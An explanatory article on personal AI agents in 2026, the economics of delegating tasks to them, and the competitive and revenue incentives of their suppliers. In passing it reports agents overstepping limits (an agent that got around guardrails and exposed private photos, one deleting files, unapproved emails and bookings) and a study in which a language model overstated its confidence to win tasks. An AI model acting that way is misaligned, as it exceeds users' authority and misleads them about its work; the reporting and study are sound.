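# Personal AI Agents: Why Competition Pushes People to Delegate, and What Follows When Many Agents Act

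## Personal AI agents and the claim that competition will spread them

A personal AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks for one person through that person's accounts, devices and money. An agent can buy a plane ticket, for example, whereas older assistants only recommend a flight. The person or organisation an agent acts for is called its principal, a term from economics and law. OpenAI released an early agent, Operator, in January 2025, and by late 2026 most of the large technology companies had their own. Some researchers expect competition to spread agents much further. They think people and firms that insist on checking every step will fall behind those that let agents work without such checks.

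Personal agents resemble chatbots, voice assistants and scripted automations, but differ from all three. *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark* (Shivam, 2026) separates agents from chatbots, which generate replies within a conversation, and from traditional voice assistants, which rely on predefined commands and a limited set of supported services. A scripted automation, such as a standing order at a bank or a rule that files every invoice in one folder, acts without asking, but it can only follow steps that somebody wrote beforehand. An agent receives a goal and works out the steps itself. The legal scholar Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), compares language models to copilots, which produce useful content on request, and agents to autopilots. Companies keep adding agent functions to their chatbots, so one product can be both.

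The main personal agents of late 2026 are Meta's Muse, Google's Gemini Spark, OpenAI's dots, SpaceXAI's Grok Bot, Apple's revised Siri, and Instinct, which comes from a start-up. Spark works in the background across Gmail, Docs and Calendar, and Siri acts across the apps on Apple devices. Dots and Grok Bot each work from a computer in the cloud, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s Dots explained* (2026) and SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026).

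### One request from start to finish

Suppose a driver types "renew my car insurance for less". Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) lists lowering a bill as one use and describes the product in enough detail to trace how it would handle such a request.

The driver has said what outcome she wants but not how to get it. She has also left out most of what matters: whether she would accept a higher excess (the part of any claim that she pays herself), whether she is willing to leave her present insurer, and how big a saving would justify the trouble. A chatbot would answer with tips on comparing quotes, but an agent has to ask her about these points or guess, because it will act on the answers.

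The agent makes a plan from the goal. It might look up the current policy and its renewal date, collect quotes for the same cover, ask the present insurer to match the best one, and switch if the insurer refuses. The plan may change. If the best quote excludes drivers under 25 and the driver's son uses the car, the agent has to go back a step, whereas a fixed script would stop or, worse, carry on with the unsuitable quote.

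Muse carries out the plan on a virtual machine (a computer that Meta emulates in the cloud) with its own browser. It can open websites, fill out forms and negotiate, and it keeps working after the driver closes the app. It can access her email only if she connects the account, and she chooses whether it can just read messages or also send them. Her passwords go into secure storage, and Meta says Muse can use them without seeing them.

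Muse fills some of the gaps in the request from memory. For example, the driver may have mentioned in spring that she had stopped commuting by car, which could lower her premium because she drives less. Meta says that Muse acts on details a person mentioned only once. The driver can also tell Muse to forget specific things.

Muse checks with the driver before taking sensitive actions, which Meta says include sending an email and making a purchase. A second agent, the Sentinel, runs separately on the same machine. It must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet, and it asks the driver when it needs her permission. So Muse could presumably browse insurers' websites without asking her, but it would need her approval to email her current insurer. Quote forms are harder to classify because they don't commit her to anything, but they may send her address, date of birth and claims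 history to a dozen companies. Shivam says that deciding which actions need approval remains a challenge.

The checks can also fail. Reuters saw internal posts by Meta employees who were testing Muse in the week of its launch. According to Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026), one post described an agent that got around its guardrails and exposed someone's personal iCloud photos after being asked to identify the toys in pictures of a child's birthday party.

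Finally, Muse can pay through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe, which generates a single-use card so that the seller never receives the real card details. Link's protection for eligible purchases includes cover for lost or damaged items and free returns. These terms suit purchases such as shoes, but they would do little for a driver whose agent had bought her the wrong car insurance. She can, however, read a record of everything Muse has done and plans to do.

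The insurer in this story is the counterparty, meaning the shop, bank, person or agent on the other side of a transaction. If the insurer also replies through an agent, the exchange becomes agent-to-agent contact, in which AI agents represent both sides.

### Delegation, autonomy and adaptivity

Delegation means giving an agent a goal and the authority to choose and take the steps towards it. In the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that delegating involves assigning authority and responsibility, which brings accountability for the outcome, as well as dividing a task into manageable pieces. Their full definition of "intelligent" delegation adds clear roles and boundaries, clarity of intent, and a way for the parties to establish trust.

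Giving an agent work is different from giving it authority, as one dinner reservation shows. Jason Yeh, of the investment firm Patron Fund, asked the AI assistant Instinct to find open tables. According to International Business Times' *AI Assistant Startup Instinct Rockets to $2.5 Billion Valuation in Weeks* (2026), it booked one with a steep cancellation fee, and Yeh said he expected the company to cover the resulting $200. Yeh had never meant to authorize Instinct to make a booking, and his complaint was partly about who should be responsible for the mistake.

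Responsibility is the hard part of the definition when the delegate is software. Kolt starts from the standard American statement of agency law, in which one person agrees that another will act on her behalf and under her control, and the other consents. Muse cannot consent in that sense, and it has no money to pay damages. The agent therefore gets the authority, but some person or company must bear the liability, and Kolt leaves open which one. Kolt also borrows a test case in which a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting from $100,000. The user doesn't specify whether any platform will do, how often the agent must come back for consent, or whether it may pass parts of the job to other agents.

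How much authority a principal can sensibly give an agent depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues list a dozen or so relevant features, and two of them matter a good deal for the driver. The first is reversibility. She can ignore a quote, but once the agent has cancelled her old policy, she may not get it back on the same terms. The second is verifiability, or how easily someone can check the result. She can check the price at a glance, but she may find out what the cheaper policy leaves out only after a crash. An agent that took "for less" literally could meet the request by reducing her cover.

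A delegate may act on its own motives or withhold information, which economists call the principal-agent problem. According to Tomašev and colleagues, most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda. A badly specified goal can still do similar damage.

An agent's autonomy is how much it does without a person approving each step. Its adaptivity is how much it changes its behaviour during use in response to feedback, memory or other agents. An agent can have either without the other, but the two are easy to confuse because products like Muse and Grok Bot are sold on both.

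A trading script that sells any share whose price falls 5 per cent below what its owner paid is highly autonomous, because it may act hundreds of times a day without anyone's approval. Its orders vary with the market, but it is not adaptive, because the rule behind them stays the same however much money it loses. A film recommender is adaptive but has little autonomy. It learns from every choice the viewer makes, and its suggestions may look quite different within a month, but the viewer still decides what to watch.

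Autonomy and adaptivity both come in degrees, and a supplier can adjust them separately. When dots have no assigned task, they do background research in a read-only mode. The Indian Express reports that in this mode they cannot send messages or change anything in an app. Assigning a dot a task increases its autonomy but leaves its memory unchanged. An agent can also adapt without any retraining of the underlying model. For example, a stored note that the driver refuses to deal with a certain insurer can change what the agent does next year.

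A human approval rule requires a person to confirm an action before the agent takes it. Researchers often say that a system with such a rule has a "human in the loop". The rule lowers the agent's autonomy only where it applies, so Muse is a mixed case. It may work for hours on its own, then stop for approval before sending an email or making a purchase.

### The argument of Hammond and colleagues

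*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, contains a short argument that competition will spread personal AI agents. The report mainly classifies the ways in which groups of AI systems can fail: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal get in each other's way; conflict; and collusion, where agents cooperate in a setting, such as a market, that depends on their not doing so. The argument comes before this classification because it explains why there will be groups of AI systems to worry about. It has three premises.

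1. Technical progress and publicity will continue to drive adoption, also in high-stakes areas such as financial trading and military strategy.
2. AI systems that act autonomously and adapt while in use will have a competitive advantage over systems that do not adapt and over systems with humans in the loop.
3. The more widely people deploy such agents, the more the agents will interact with one another.

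Hammond and colleagues conclude from these that AI systems will commonly interact and adapt to one another. They offered this as a forecast, and said that such deployments in 2025 were rare or confined to tightly controlled settings such as automated warehouses.

The report's leading examples are traders and armed forces rather than consumers, though its summary lists personal assistants among the settings where large populations of agents will appear. The argument may apply less strongly to consumers because they have less to lose. A trading firm that keeps losing to faster rivals may have to close, whereas a driver who haggles badly over her insurance pays somewhat more and can keep driving.

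Evidence on adoption would have to count tasks that people actually hand over, not downloads or questions put to an agent that could have acted on them. In high-stakes fields, it would also have to distinguish systems that act from those that only advise. Hammond and colleagues mention examples of both: systems that trade million-dollar assets and systems that recommend actions to commanders in battle. The premise also includes a claim about causes. Usage that jumps after each well-publicised launch and then falls back would suggest that publicity is the main cause, while usage that rises as the models get better at the tasks, and stays up, would point to progress.

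The premise about advantage contains two comparisons, one about autonomy and one about adaptivity. An agent can have either without the other, so each comparison needs its own test. The first test would give the same agent the same tasks with and without a person confirming its actions, to see whether approval slows it down or saves it from mistakes. The second would keep the approval rule fixed and switch the agent's memory on and off, to see what adaptation is worth. Both tests have to count errors as well as speed, including errors that cost the principal nothing. For example, an agent might cancel a driver's old insurance policy a day before the new one starts, and the driver might hit a cyclist in the gap. If the cyclist ends up paying for treatment, that is an external cost, meaning harm from an agent's error that falls on someone other than its principal or supplier. An unsupervised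 system can look better than a supervised one simply because nobody counted such costs.

Better results in a test also do not establish competitive pressure, which is a loss that a person or firm suffers by not adopting what rivals adopt. Whether an agent creates such pressure depends on the kind of benefit it brings. If it saves the driver an afternoon on the phone, her gain is productive, meaning that it does not come at anyone else's expense, and her neighbour is no worse off for making the calls himself. If it books the last restaurant table on a Saturday night, her gain is positional, meaning that she gets ahead of others and somebody else goes without. Insurance could go either way. An insurer that gives discounts to every customer with a haggling agent may recover the money from customers without one, which would give the neighbour a reason to get an agent whether or not he wants one.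 Evidence of pressure would therefore include what happens to people who do not use agents.

The number of agents in use is a poor test of the premise about interaction on its own. A million agents that deal only with websites built for human customers have no contact with one another, so a better measure is the number of exchanges with an agent at each end. That count would still miss the ways agents can affect one another without communicating. One is through correlated behaviour, in which many agents do the same thing at once because they share a model, data or instructions. For example, thousands of agents running on the same model might send their principals to the same cheap insurer in the same week, leading the insurer to raise its prices.

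## When handing over a task pays

Leave rivals aside for now and take only the driver who wants cheaper car insurance. If she hands the renewal to an agent, she saves the time the job would have taken her. In return she has to explain what she wants and check what comes back, she may pay a fee, and she runs the risk that the agent gets it wrong. Her position is roughly this:

net gain = w(T − S − V) − f − (1 − q)L

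Here w is the value of an hour of her time, T is the time the task would take her, S is the time it takes to specify it, and V is the time it takes to check the result. The fee is f, q is the chance that the result is right, and L is what she loses if she misses an error. Delegation is worthwhile when the net gain is above zero.

Suppose, for illustration, that the renewal would take her 90 minutes, she needs 5 minutes to explain it and 10 to check it, she values her time at $30 an hour, and the agent is free. She saves 75 minutes, worth $37.50. Suppose the agent gets the policy right 85 per cent of the time. If a wrong policy costs her $100, her expected loss is $15, which leaves a gain of $22.50. If it costs her $300, her expected loss is $45, and she is $7.50 worse off than if she had made the calls herself. In that case the agent would have to be right 87.5 per cent of the time for her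 to break even.

A longer check raises V, but it also raises q, because she catches more mistakes before they cost her money. If she spent 20 minutes on the check instead of 10, and that raised q to 92 per cent, the $300 case would become a gain of $8.50. A longer check helps only with mistakes she can see, not with gaps in the cover that come to light after a crash. Being able to reverse a mistake lowers L. If the insurer lets her cancel within a fortnight at no charge, a wrong policy that she notices in time means losing an hour or so rather than $300.

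The formula slightly understates the value of delegating because it assumes the driver never makes a mistake herself. If she would pick a bad policy 5 per cent of the time, only the other 10 percentage points of the agent's error rate should count against it, and the original $300 case becomes a gain of $7.50.

It also assumes that she would otherwise do the task and would rather not. A driver who would simply have let her old policy renew saves no time, so her only benefit is whatever the agent gets off the premium. Other people enjoy the task. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, says that 80 per cent of travellers enjoy planning their trips, according to the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita. For them, an evening spent comparing places to stay isn't much of a burden.

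Handing over a short task saves little. Rzeczpospolita also reports that Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, puts the average time to order a ride in the app at about 50 seconds. At $30 an hour, that time is worth 42 cents, the most an agent could save even if it needed no instructions, charged nothing and never made a mistake. If telling it the destination and checking the pick-up point took 20 seconds, the saving would fall to 25 cents, and a $10 mistake once in every 40 rides would cancel it out. Reordering a favourite meal takes about 90 seconds, according to Under30CEO's *AI Agent Adoption Gets a Reality Check From Uber's Earnings*, so the possible saving there is also small. Uber may well prefer customers to stay in its own app, but anyone with a phone can check the timing. The small saving may partly explain why agents had booked hardly any rides by the autumn of 2026.

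A standing instruction makes delegating somewhat more worthwhile. She might spend two minutes setting up "Get me a car to the station whenever I have a morning meeting in town", or about a second per ride over a hundred rides. Even then, she can save at most 42 cents a trip.

### How much time agents save

*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026) uses data from Perplexity, an AI search company, to compare two of its products on office tasks. Search answers questions and cites its sources, and the user does the rest. Computer, released in February 2026, takes a goal and browses, writes code and documents, uses outside services and passes parts of the work to other agents. One of the paper's two contact authors, Jerry Ma, works at Perplexity, so the company has in part evaluated its own product.

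The paper starts from a model that resembles the formula above. Each task has a number of steps, and its cost is a fixed amount plus an amount per step. With a chatbot the fixed cost is small, because the user only has to type a question, but she then has to plan every step, read the answer and carry it out. With an agent each step is cheap, but she has to spell out the whole job at the start and review it at the end. The agent is therefore the cheaper choice only above a certain number of steps:

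threshold = (agent's fixed cost − chatbot's fixed cost) ÷ (chatbot's cost per step − agent's cost per step)

The researchers illustrate this with four tasks and a user who can spend 87 units of time and money in total. They set the chatbot's fixed cost at 1 and its cost per step at 17, and the agent's fixed cost at 18 and its cost per step at 1.

| Steps in the task | Value when finished | Cost with a chatbot | Cost with an agent |
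|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| 2 | 50 | 35 | 20 |
| 3 | 70 | 52 | 21 |
| 10 | 200 | 171 | 28 |

With only a chatbot, the best she can do is the two-step and three-step tasks, which use all 87 of her units and are worth 120 together. With an agent as well, she can keep using the chatbot for the one-step task and do all four tasks with the same 87 units. Together, the four are worth 340.

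The general predictions are weaker than the result in the example. Access to an agent never shrinks the set of tasks that fit within a user's budget and never lowers the total value of what she gets done. If she was already using her whole budget, her surplus (value minus cost) cannot fall either. These results follow almost automatically, because she can always ignore the agent and because every finished task in the model delivers its full value. The model has no equivalent of (1 − q)L, so it cannot represent the driver who loses $7.50 by delegating.

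To measure the costs of doing the same task both ways, the researchers searched for users who had typed nearly identical opening requests into Search and Computer between 27 February and 27 May 2026, and drew 10,000 such pairs from 8,357 users. They kept only Computer sessions in which the agent had acted, such as by running code or working through a web page, rather than just answering. Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for Search. It paused to ask the user for something in 38 per cent of sessions, most often for approval.

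The researchers report that Computer cut the time for a task by 87 per cent, from 269 minutes to 36, and the cost by 94 per cent, but they did not time a person doing the work. They estimated the 269 minutes (T in the formula) by counting Computer's actions and assigning each one the time a skilled professional would need: 5 minutes for a terminal command, 10 for editing a file and 15 for writing a new one. The 36 minutes consist of 26 minutes of machine time and an assumed 10 minutes for the user to write the request and review the output (S + V). Counting actions this way overstates the saving when an agent takes a roundabout route, because every needless command adds five minutes to the estimated human time.

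The researchers also estimated the human time in other ways. A language model that saw only the text of the requests estimated 227 minutes. In interviews, 25 Computer users compared some of their tasks with how they had worked before, and the median speed-up among those who gave figures was about 25-fold. The researchers also calculated that Computer would still save time on average if their estimated minutes per action were up to seven times too high. Computer therefore probably did save time on long jobs, but the amount is very uncertain.

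The amount of time saved matters once the agent can make mistakes. Suppose the driver's time is worth $30 an hour, the agent is right 85 per cent of the time, and the fee is $7, the middle of the $4 to $10 that a Computer task costs in model use. If a job really would have taken 269 minutes, handing it over pays unless a mistake costs more than about $800. If the job would have taken a seventh of that time, the limit falls to about $50.

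*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* also tests the model's assumptions about costs, with mixed success. The gap between the two ways of working grew by 2.4 minutes with each extra step. This matches the model's prediction, but the result was almost guaranteed because the researchers had calculated the human time by adding up minutes per action. To estimate the fixed cost, they counted the characters users typed. The median was 652 in a Computer session and 448 in a Search session, which fits the idea that an agent needs a fuller brief. But typing covers only S, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not measure checking, the part of the fixed cost that grows when a mistake would be more serious.

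They did look for signs of poor quality, and found that users showed clear dissatisfaction, such as asking again or reporting an error, after 1.3 per cent of Computer's responses and 2.9 per cent of Search's. These rates are encouraging, but they don't measure q, because a user who overlooks a mistake looks satisfied. The pairs themselves may also be biased. People may type the same request into a second product because the first gave a poor answer, and if they usually tried Search first, the comparison would make Search look worse than it normally is.

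Timing work in a randomised trial can give different results from estimating it. The paper cites a 2025 experiment by Becker and colleagues, who assigned AI tools at random and found that experienced open-source developers worked 19 per cent slower with them. The developers used older, interactive tools, so the result doesn't carry over to Computer, but it is a good reason not to rely on estimated times.

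People mostly hand Computer the kind of work for which the model predicts a gain. In a sample of 100,000 requests, 26 per cent were for research and analysis and 19 per cent for documents and similar products. Software and finance were the most common subjects. In 2025 Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern among early users of Perplexity's Comet browser, who concentrated on productivity and learning. Errands like the driver's are scarce in these data. Consumer goods, travel and local matters together make up about 7 per cent of the matched pairs, and consumer goods show the smallest time saving of any named subject, at 79 per cent. The researchers add that heavy users and paying subscribers were overrepresented in this period.

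The same people also used the agent for different work. On average, 59 per cent of a user's Computer requests fell outside the user's main occupation, compared with 50 per cent of Search requests, and 23 per cent of Computer requests involved at least one work task that never appeared in the sampled Search requests. The researchers conclude that agents let people take on tasks that are hard to produce but relatively easy to check. That seems right for a simple website, which the owner can check by clicking through the pages, but doubtful for a contract or a tax calculation, where someone from outside the field is unlikely to spot a mistake. In those cases, most of the errors people miss may be in work they could not have attempted without an agent.

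### Why the error rate is hard to know

The driver can estimate T, S and V fairly well from experience, but she can learn almost nothing about q that way because she renews her insurance only once a year. Even after a hundred renewals with an agent that is right 85 per cent of the time, her estimate of q would be accurate only to within about 7 percentage points, and in the $300 example she was only 2.5 points short of breaking even. She has to rely on other people's tests, or on what the agent and its supplier tell her.

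Tests are hard to design because the right result depends on things the customer hasn't mentioned. The payments company Visa (2026) published a benchmark in November that addresses this problem. In one scenario, a customer wants a television and mentions a brand that a relative recommended, but leaves out the budget and the features needed for gaming and family videos. The AI model has to find these out in conversation, then choose a suitable product or buy nothing if nothing fits. A run passes only if the model both uncovers every requirement and makes the correct decision.

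Visa ran 22 models from 12 laboratories through 15 such scenarios, three times each. They passed 57.2 per cent of runs overall, with the best models at 82.2 per cent and the worst at 28.9 per cent. The five models that uncovered the most hidden requirements averaged 70.2 per cent, against 44.4 per cent for the five that uncovered the fewest, so asking good questions seems to be a large part of the skill. Asking questions also takes up the customer's time, because every question she answers adds to S.

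The 57 per cent should not go into the formula as q, because many failed runs ended without a purchase, which wastes the customer's time but not her money. According to Visa, 54 per cent of the failed runs ended in a purchase, or about 23 per cent of all runs. In these the model either recommended something unsuitable or had not asked enough to know whether it was suitable, and some purchases of the second kind may have suited the customer anyway. The rate of bad purchases was therefore below 23 per cent. That is still high for a laptop, though perhaps tolerable for a hair dryer that the shop will take back.

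The models passed all three attempts at a scenario only 34.2 per cent of the time. Visa presents this as a problem of consistency, and it is one, but the figure would have been about 19 per cent if every attempt had had the same independent 57 per cent chance of passing. The failures must therefore have clustered in particular models or scenarios. This is mildly good news for users, because they can learn something about which agent to trust with which purchase. The five models that cost the most per run passed 67.1 per cent of the time and the five cheapest 50.2 per cent, so a higher f can buy a higher q.

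Visa has a commercial interest in poor scores because it sells Visa Intelligent Commerce, a set of products it describes as a way to build trust in shopping by agents. The test also covered models rather than finished products. An agent like Muse might already have the customer's budget in its memory, which would help, but it would also have to complete checkout and payment, which the benchmark did not yet include.

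Even with a complete brief, the driver sees only the quote the agent returns, not how thoroughly it looked. An agent that tried three insurers and one that tried thirty can produce equally tidy summaries. Economists call this hidden effort. More work by the agent costs its supplier more money. A Computer task costs $4 to $10, compared with about 5 cents for Search. A supplier that charges a flat monthly price keeps whatever it saves when an agent stops early. The driver could count the insurers in Muse's record of its actions, but that would add to the time she spends checking.

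She could also ask the agent how confident it is. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies whether she should believe the answer. In its model, a user can do a task herself, which always works but takes effort, or pay an agent that may fail a fee that burdens her less than the effort would. The agent knows whether its chance of success on the task is high or low, and it reports one or the other. It collects the fee even if it fails. She doesn't know how able the agent is, or whether it is honest or trying to maximise its fees, and she sees how it performs only on the tasks she delegates.

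She should delegate when the chance of success is greater than 1 − (e − c)/r, where e is the cost of her own effort, c is the fee and r is the value of a successful result. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that success is worth $100 to her, her own effort costs $30 and the fee is $10. The chance of success then has to be above 80 per cent. This rule is the delegation formula in another form, with the value of the failed task as the loss.

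Arghal and colleagues prove that, when the game has two rounds, honest reporting by a fee-seeking agent is never an equilibrium, meaning it cannot last once both sides respond sensibly to each other. Suppose the user believes every report. When an agent reports high confidence and then fails, she blames bad luck, since a task that is likely to succeed can still fail. An agent that bluffs on a hard task therefore loses no trust by failing, and it collects a fee it would have missed by reporting honestly. This gives the agent a reason to bluff, so the user would be wrong to believe every report.

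How much the agent exaggerates its confidence depends on how it weighs today's fee against future ones. If it puts enough weight on today's fee, exaggerating is its only best response. It can also have a reason to understate its confidence, because then the user does the task herself and never sees a failure that would damage the agent's reputation. It has this reason only when she thinks fewer than half of agents are honest.

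The researchers then put a language model in the agent's place and told it its true chance of success, so that any false report would come from the incentive and not from ignorance. The model reported high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it was likely to fail. They calculate that this way of reporting would eliminate 68 per cent of the gains from delegation. Even if the user understood exactly how the agent reported, 71 per cent of that loss would remain, because the reports would no longer contain the information she needed.

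This doesn't show that Muse or Gemini Spark exaggerates, since the researchers gave their model an incentive to get the work. They argue that such an incentive need not be deliberate, because training on human feedback can make models manipulative or flattering. The incentive also depends heavily on how suppliers earn their money. A supplier that takes a commission on each purchase is in much the same position as the agent in the game, but having to refund bad purchases would change that, because the supplier would lose money when its agent failed. A refund would also lower L for the driver. It would have to cover bad choices, not just lost or damaged goods.

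## Why companies race to offer assistants that act alone

A driver who renews her insurance through the free version of Muse pays Meta nothing, although her agent takes up a computer in Meta's cloud and may work for hours. Meta can afford this for a while, but it expects to spend more than $130 billion on AI chips and other infrastructure in 2026, according to Khaleej Times, and wants income from something besides advertising. Instinct, a start-up with far less money, also charges nothing. Both companies are betting that whoever signs the driver up first can earn money from her later.

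### The race in order

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger created OpenClaw, the program that started the current wave of personal AI agents. The Indian Express' *Elon Musk’s answer to Claude Cowork* dates its release to November 2025. It was free to run and worked directly in the apps on a user's computer. It became popular with developers, but Summer Yue of Meta reported that an OpenClaw agent had deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

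Meta modelled Muse on OpenClaw, but in April 2026 it postponed the release to make the agent more secure. Other companies released their agents first. On 11 August SpaceXAI released a beta of Grok Bot, built with the coding company Cursor, to paying subscribers. The Israeli newspaper Globes reports that in the same month Instinct gave each user five invitations to pass on, and that some were soon for sale on eBay, although the service was free.

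Investors were at least as keen. Instinct raised $75 million in early August at a valuation of more than $500 million, and another $250 million later that month at $2.5 billion, according to International Business Times. On 28 September it announced a further $1 billion at a valuation of $10 billion (Martinez-Pogue, 2026, *Personal Assistant AI Biz Instinct Reaches $10B Valuation*).

Meta released Muse on 8 September, between those last two rounds. Four weeks earlier, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had published an essay imagining an AI agent for everyone (*Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Meta offered Muse only in the United States at first, with a free version and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month for heavier use.

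Apple's revised Siri reached iPhones later in September in a system update. OpenAI announced dots on 29 September, initially for its more expensive plans. Keverenge (2026) described dots as a reply to Meta in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, and OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, accidentally called them "Muse" in an interview, according to The Indian Express. But three weeks is very little time to build such a product, so OpenAI had probably started before Muse came out, and Muse can at most have affected the timing. Grok Bot is older than Muse, so it cannot be an answer to it. Google's Gemini Spark was still in beta in mid-October and, in the view of the technology writer Siegler (2026) in *The AI Assistant Wars*, was attracting much less attention.

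The pace of releases did not slow in the autumn. Grok Bot left beta on 2 November. A week later, on the same day, Meta put Muse on smartwatches and OpenAI let users connect several of their own computers to one dot. Meta released Muse in Britain towards the end of November. In December OpenAI opened dots to subscribers of ChatGPT Plus, its cheaper plan, almost everywhere, including the European Economic Area and Britain, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI открыла доступ к ИИ-агентам Dots для подписчиков ChatGPT Plus* (2026).

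### What the suppliers hope to gain

Shops pay to reach customers who are deciding what to buy. Herrera (2026) points out in *Meta’s Muse AI is exploding in popularity—and drawing heated backlash* that Amazon makes a good deal of its profit from the advertisements people see while they shop there, and that an agent that goes straight to the product skips them. A company that supplies the driver's agent could decide which insurers she hears about and charge them for the introduction. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, expects that either consumers will benefit or the companies that control access to them will demand a higher cut of each sale.

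People still spend little through agents compared with what investors expect. Instinct's founder, Noah Shinn, says that purchases through his agent are running at about $1 billion a year, half of them for travel. Globes reports the figure as "nearing" that level, while Huxiu's *对话Instinct创始人* (2026), a Chinese version of the same podcast interview, puts it above. This is users' total spending. If Instinct kept 2 per cent of it, the company would take in $20 million a year, a five-hundredth of its valuation. Its investors are counting on agents to make more purchases and on shops to cooperate. Marks & Spencer, Currys, Sainsbury's and easyJet have signed agreements that make their apps and websites easier for Muse to use, according to the payments publication The Paypers, but Amazon has blocked Muse.

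Companies also hurry because an agent becomes harder to leave the longer someone uses it. The first time a person asks Instinct to plan a holiday, she has to explain her budget, the flight times she likes and the kind of hotel she wants, but the next time she doesn't. In the delegation formula, S (the time it takes to specify a task) falls with the agent she already has and returns to its old level if she switches. She would also have to reconnect her email, calendar and bank card.

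Shinn says that people usually take two to three weeks to hand over something as sensitive as a card or a mailbox. He says about 80 per cent of those who link at least one such account and find the agent useful stay for the long term. This doesn't show that linking an account makes people stay, because people who already like an agent are the ones who trust it with their bank card, and Shinn counts only those who found it useful. Instinct also opened up more widely only in August, so by the end of September most users can't have had it long enough to count as long-term users.

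Other evidence from 2026 suggests that early users switched freely between assistants. One investor tried Hermes, OpenClaw, Tasklet and Grok Bot before settling on Instinct. Globes reports that another, Katie Jacobs Stanton, cut off Instinct's access to her mailbox after it sent an email in her name without her approval. Leaving completely was harder. One user disconnected her Google account but found that Instinct went on summarising her emails because it had kept copies. For now, suppliers are probably motivated more by the fear that customers will become hard to win back than by proof that they already are.

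Large companies can also put an agent into an app that people already have. Muse works inside WhatsApp, and Meta can promote it to the more than 3.6 billion users of its services. Dots are built into ChatGPT, and Siri comes with every new iPhone. This plainly helped Muse, which was still the most popular app in Apple's store a month after its launch. But Siegler recalls that OpenAI's video app Sora held the top place for only a few days, even though OpenAI promoted it through ChatGPT. Siri has the best distribution but can do less than Muse or dots, and Google's many users haven't made Spark a success. Instinct had no app and required an invitation, yet by Shinn's account its number of users was growing by 10 to 11 per cent a day. That rate doubles the number of users every week, so it can't have lasted long, but it shows that people will seek out an agent they have heard good things about.

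Fourth, when several companies offer agents that read a person's email and book her flights, each wants its own agent to need less supervision. SpaceXAI advertised bots that finish a job and return only when something needs approval. Its designers wrote in *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) that they wanted an agent that "can carry responsibility on its own". By November the company had begun to call itself SpaceXSI, and its *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026) promised bots that take on work "without being asked". The text underneath describes something slightly more limited, bots that notice work that needs doing and offer to take it on.

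Suppliers have been much more cautious about letting agents spend money. Muse asks before making a purchase. Dots do too, and their users can set rules for when an agent acts alone, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches Autonomous AI Dots Agents For ChatGPT Users*. OpenAI reworked its confirmation system when it opened dots to more subscribers in December. In 2026, companies competed mostly over letting agents start work unprompted and continue in the background. Hammond and colleagues predicted a stronger trend, in which systems without a human in the loop beat systems with one.

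Companies still face some pressure to make their agents ask for approval less often. Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action start approving without reading, which makes the approvals worthless. Muse therefore lets lower-risk tasks go ahead once the user has authorised them, and users can limit a permission to one task, one service, one transaction or a period of time. The reasoning is sound, but it is also convenient for Meta, because an agent that interrupts less is more pleasant to use. Someone who tries two agents for a week can easily tell which one asks fewer questions, but not whether that is because it judges risk well or because its makers were careless.

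Autonomy may not set a product apart for long if every rival has it within a few months. By the autumn, Muse, dots and Grok Bot each had a cloud computer and a memory, could work in the background, and required approval before sensitive steps. Even Friar mixed two of them up. Companies still have to offer autonomy, because a product without it would be at a disadvantage.

### What each way of earning money rewards

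Instinct plans to charge sellers a commission and users nothing. Shinn compares this to Apple Pay and American Express, and says it keeps the company on the user's side. The comparison is only partly right, because Apple Pay doesn't choose what people buy.

Suppose two insurers offer the driver the same cover, one for $800 and the other for $900. If the cheaper insurer pays a commission of 2 per cent and the more expensive one pays 8 per cent, the agent's supplier earns $16 when she gets the better deal and $72 when she gets the worse one. If every insurer pays 5 per cent, the supplier earns $40 or $45. A uniform rate therefore cuts the reward for misleading her from $56 to $5. But the best result might be for her present insurer to match the lower price, or for her to sell the car and buy no insurance, and the supplier would earn no commission from either. Cancelling unused subscriptions,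 one of Shinn's favourite examples of what Instinct does well, brings in no commission either. Instinct presumably does it because it wins customers.

Advertising rewards an agent for sending users to whoever pays. Shinn rejects advertising and paid ranking, arguing that an agent that is cleverer than its user and serves advertisers would be a dangerous persuader. Meta, which earns most of its revenue from advertising, has kept ads out of Muse so far and says it does not pass conversations to its ad systems. At the launch, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the company was exploring "commerce opportunities", and The Week's *Muse* describes a small fee on every purchase as the long-term plan. Such a fee would amount to advertising if sellers could offer a higher one to be chosen more often.

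A supplier that charges a subscription earns the same whichever policy the driver buys, so the subscription gives it no reason to steer her. Grok Bot and dots both depend on subscriptions. But under a flat price, the supplier also gains when its agent stops early. Charging by use would remove that incentive but give the supplier a reason to let agents run longer than necessary. OpenAI has postponed the choice for most of its customers by temporarily raising the limits on dots, though it starts billing large organisations in January 2027.

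How much this matters depends on what an agent costs to run. Shinn claims that always-on agents will need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as chatbots that wait for a question, because more than 90 per cent of their work will happen in the background as they check mail, calendars and transactions. He is a founder with an interest in this estimate, since he argues that Instinct can afford to be free because it built its own cheaper way of running models. The only comparable figures come from Perplexity, where a task for its agent costs 80 to 200 times as much as a search, but they don't cover an agent that idles and checks things all day.

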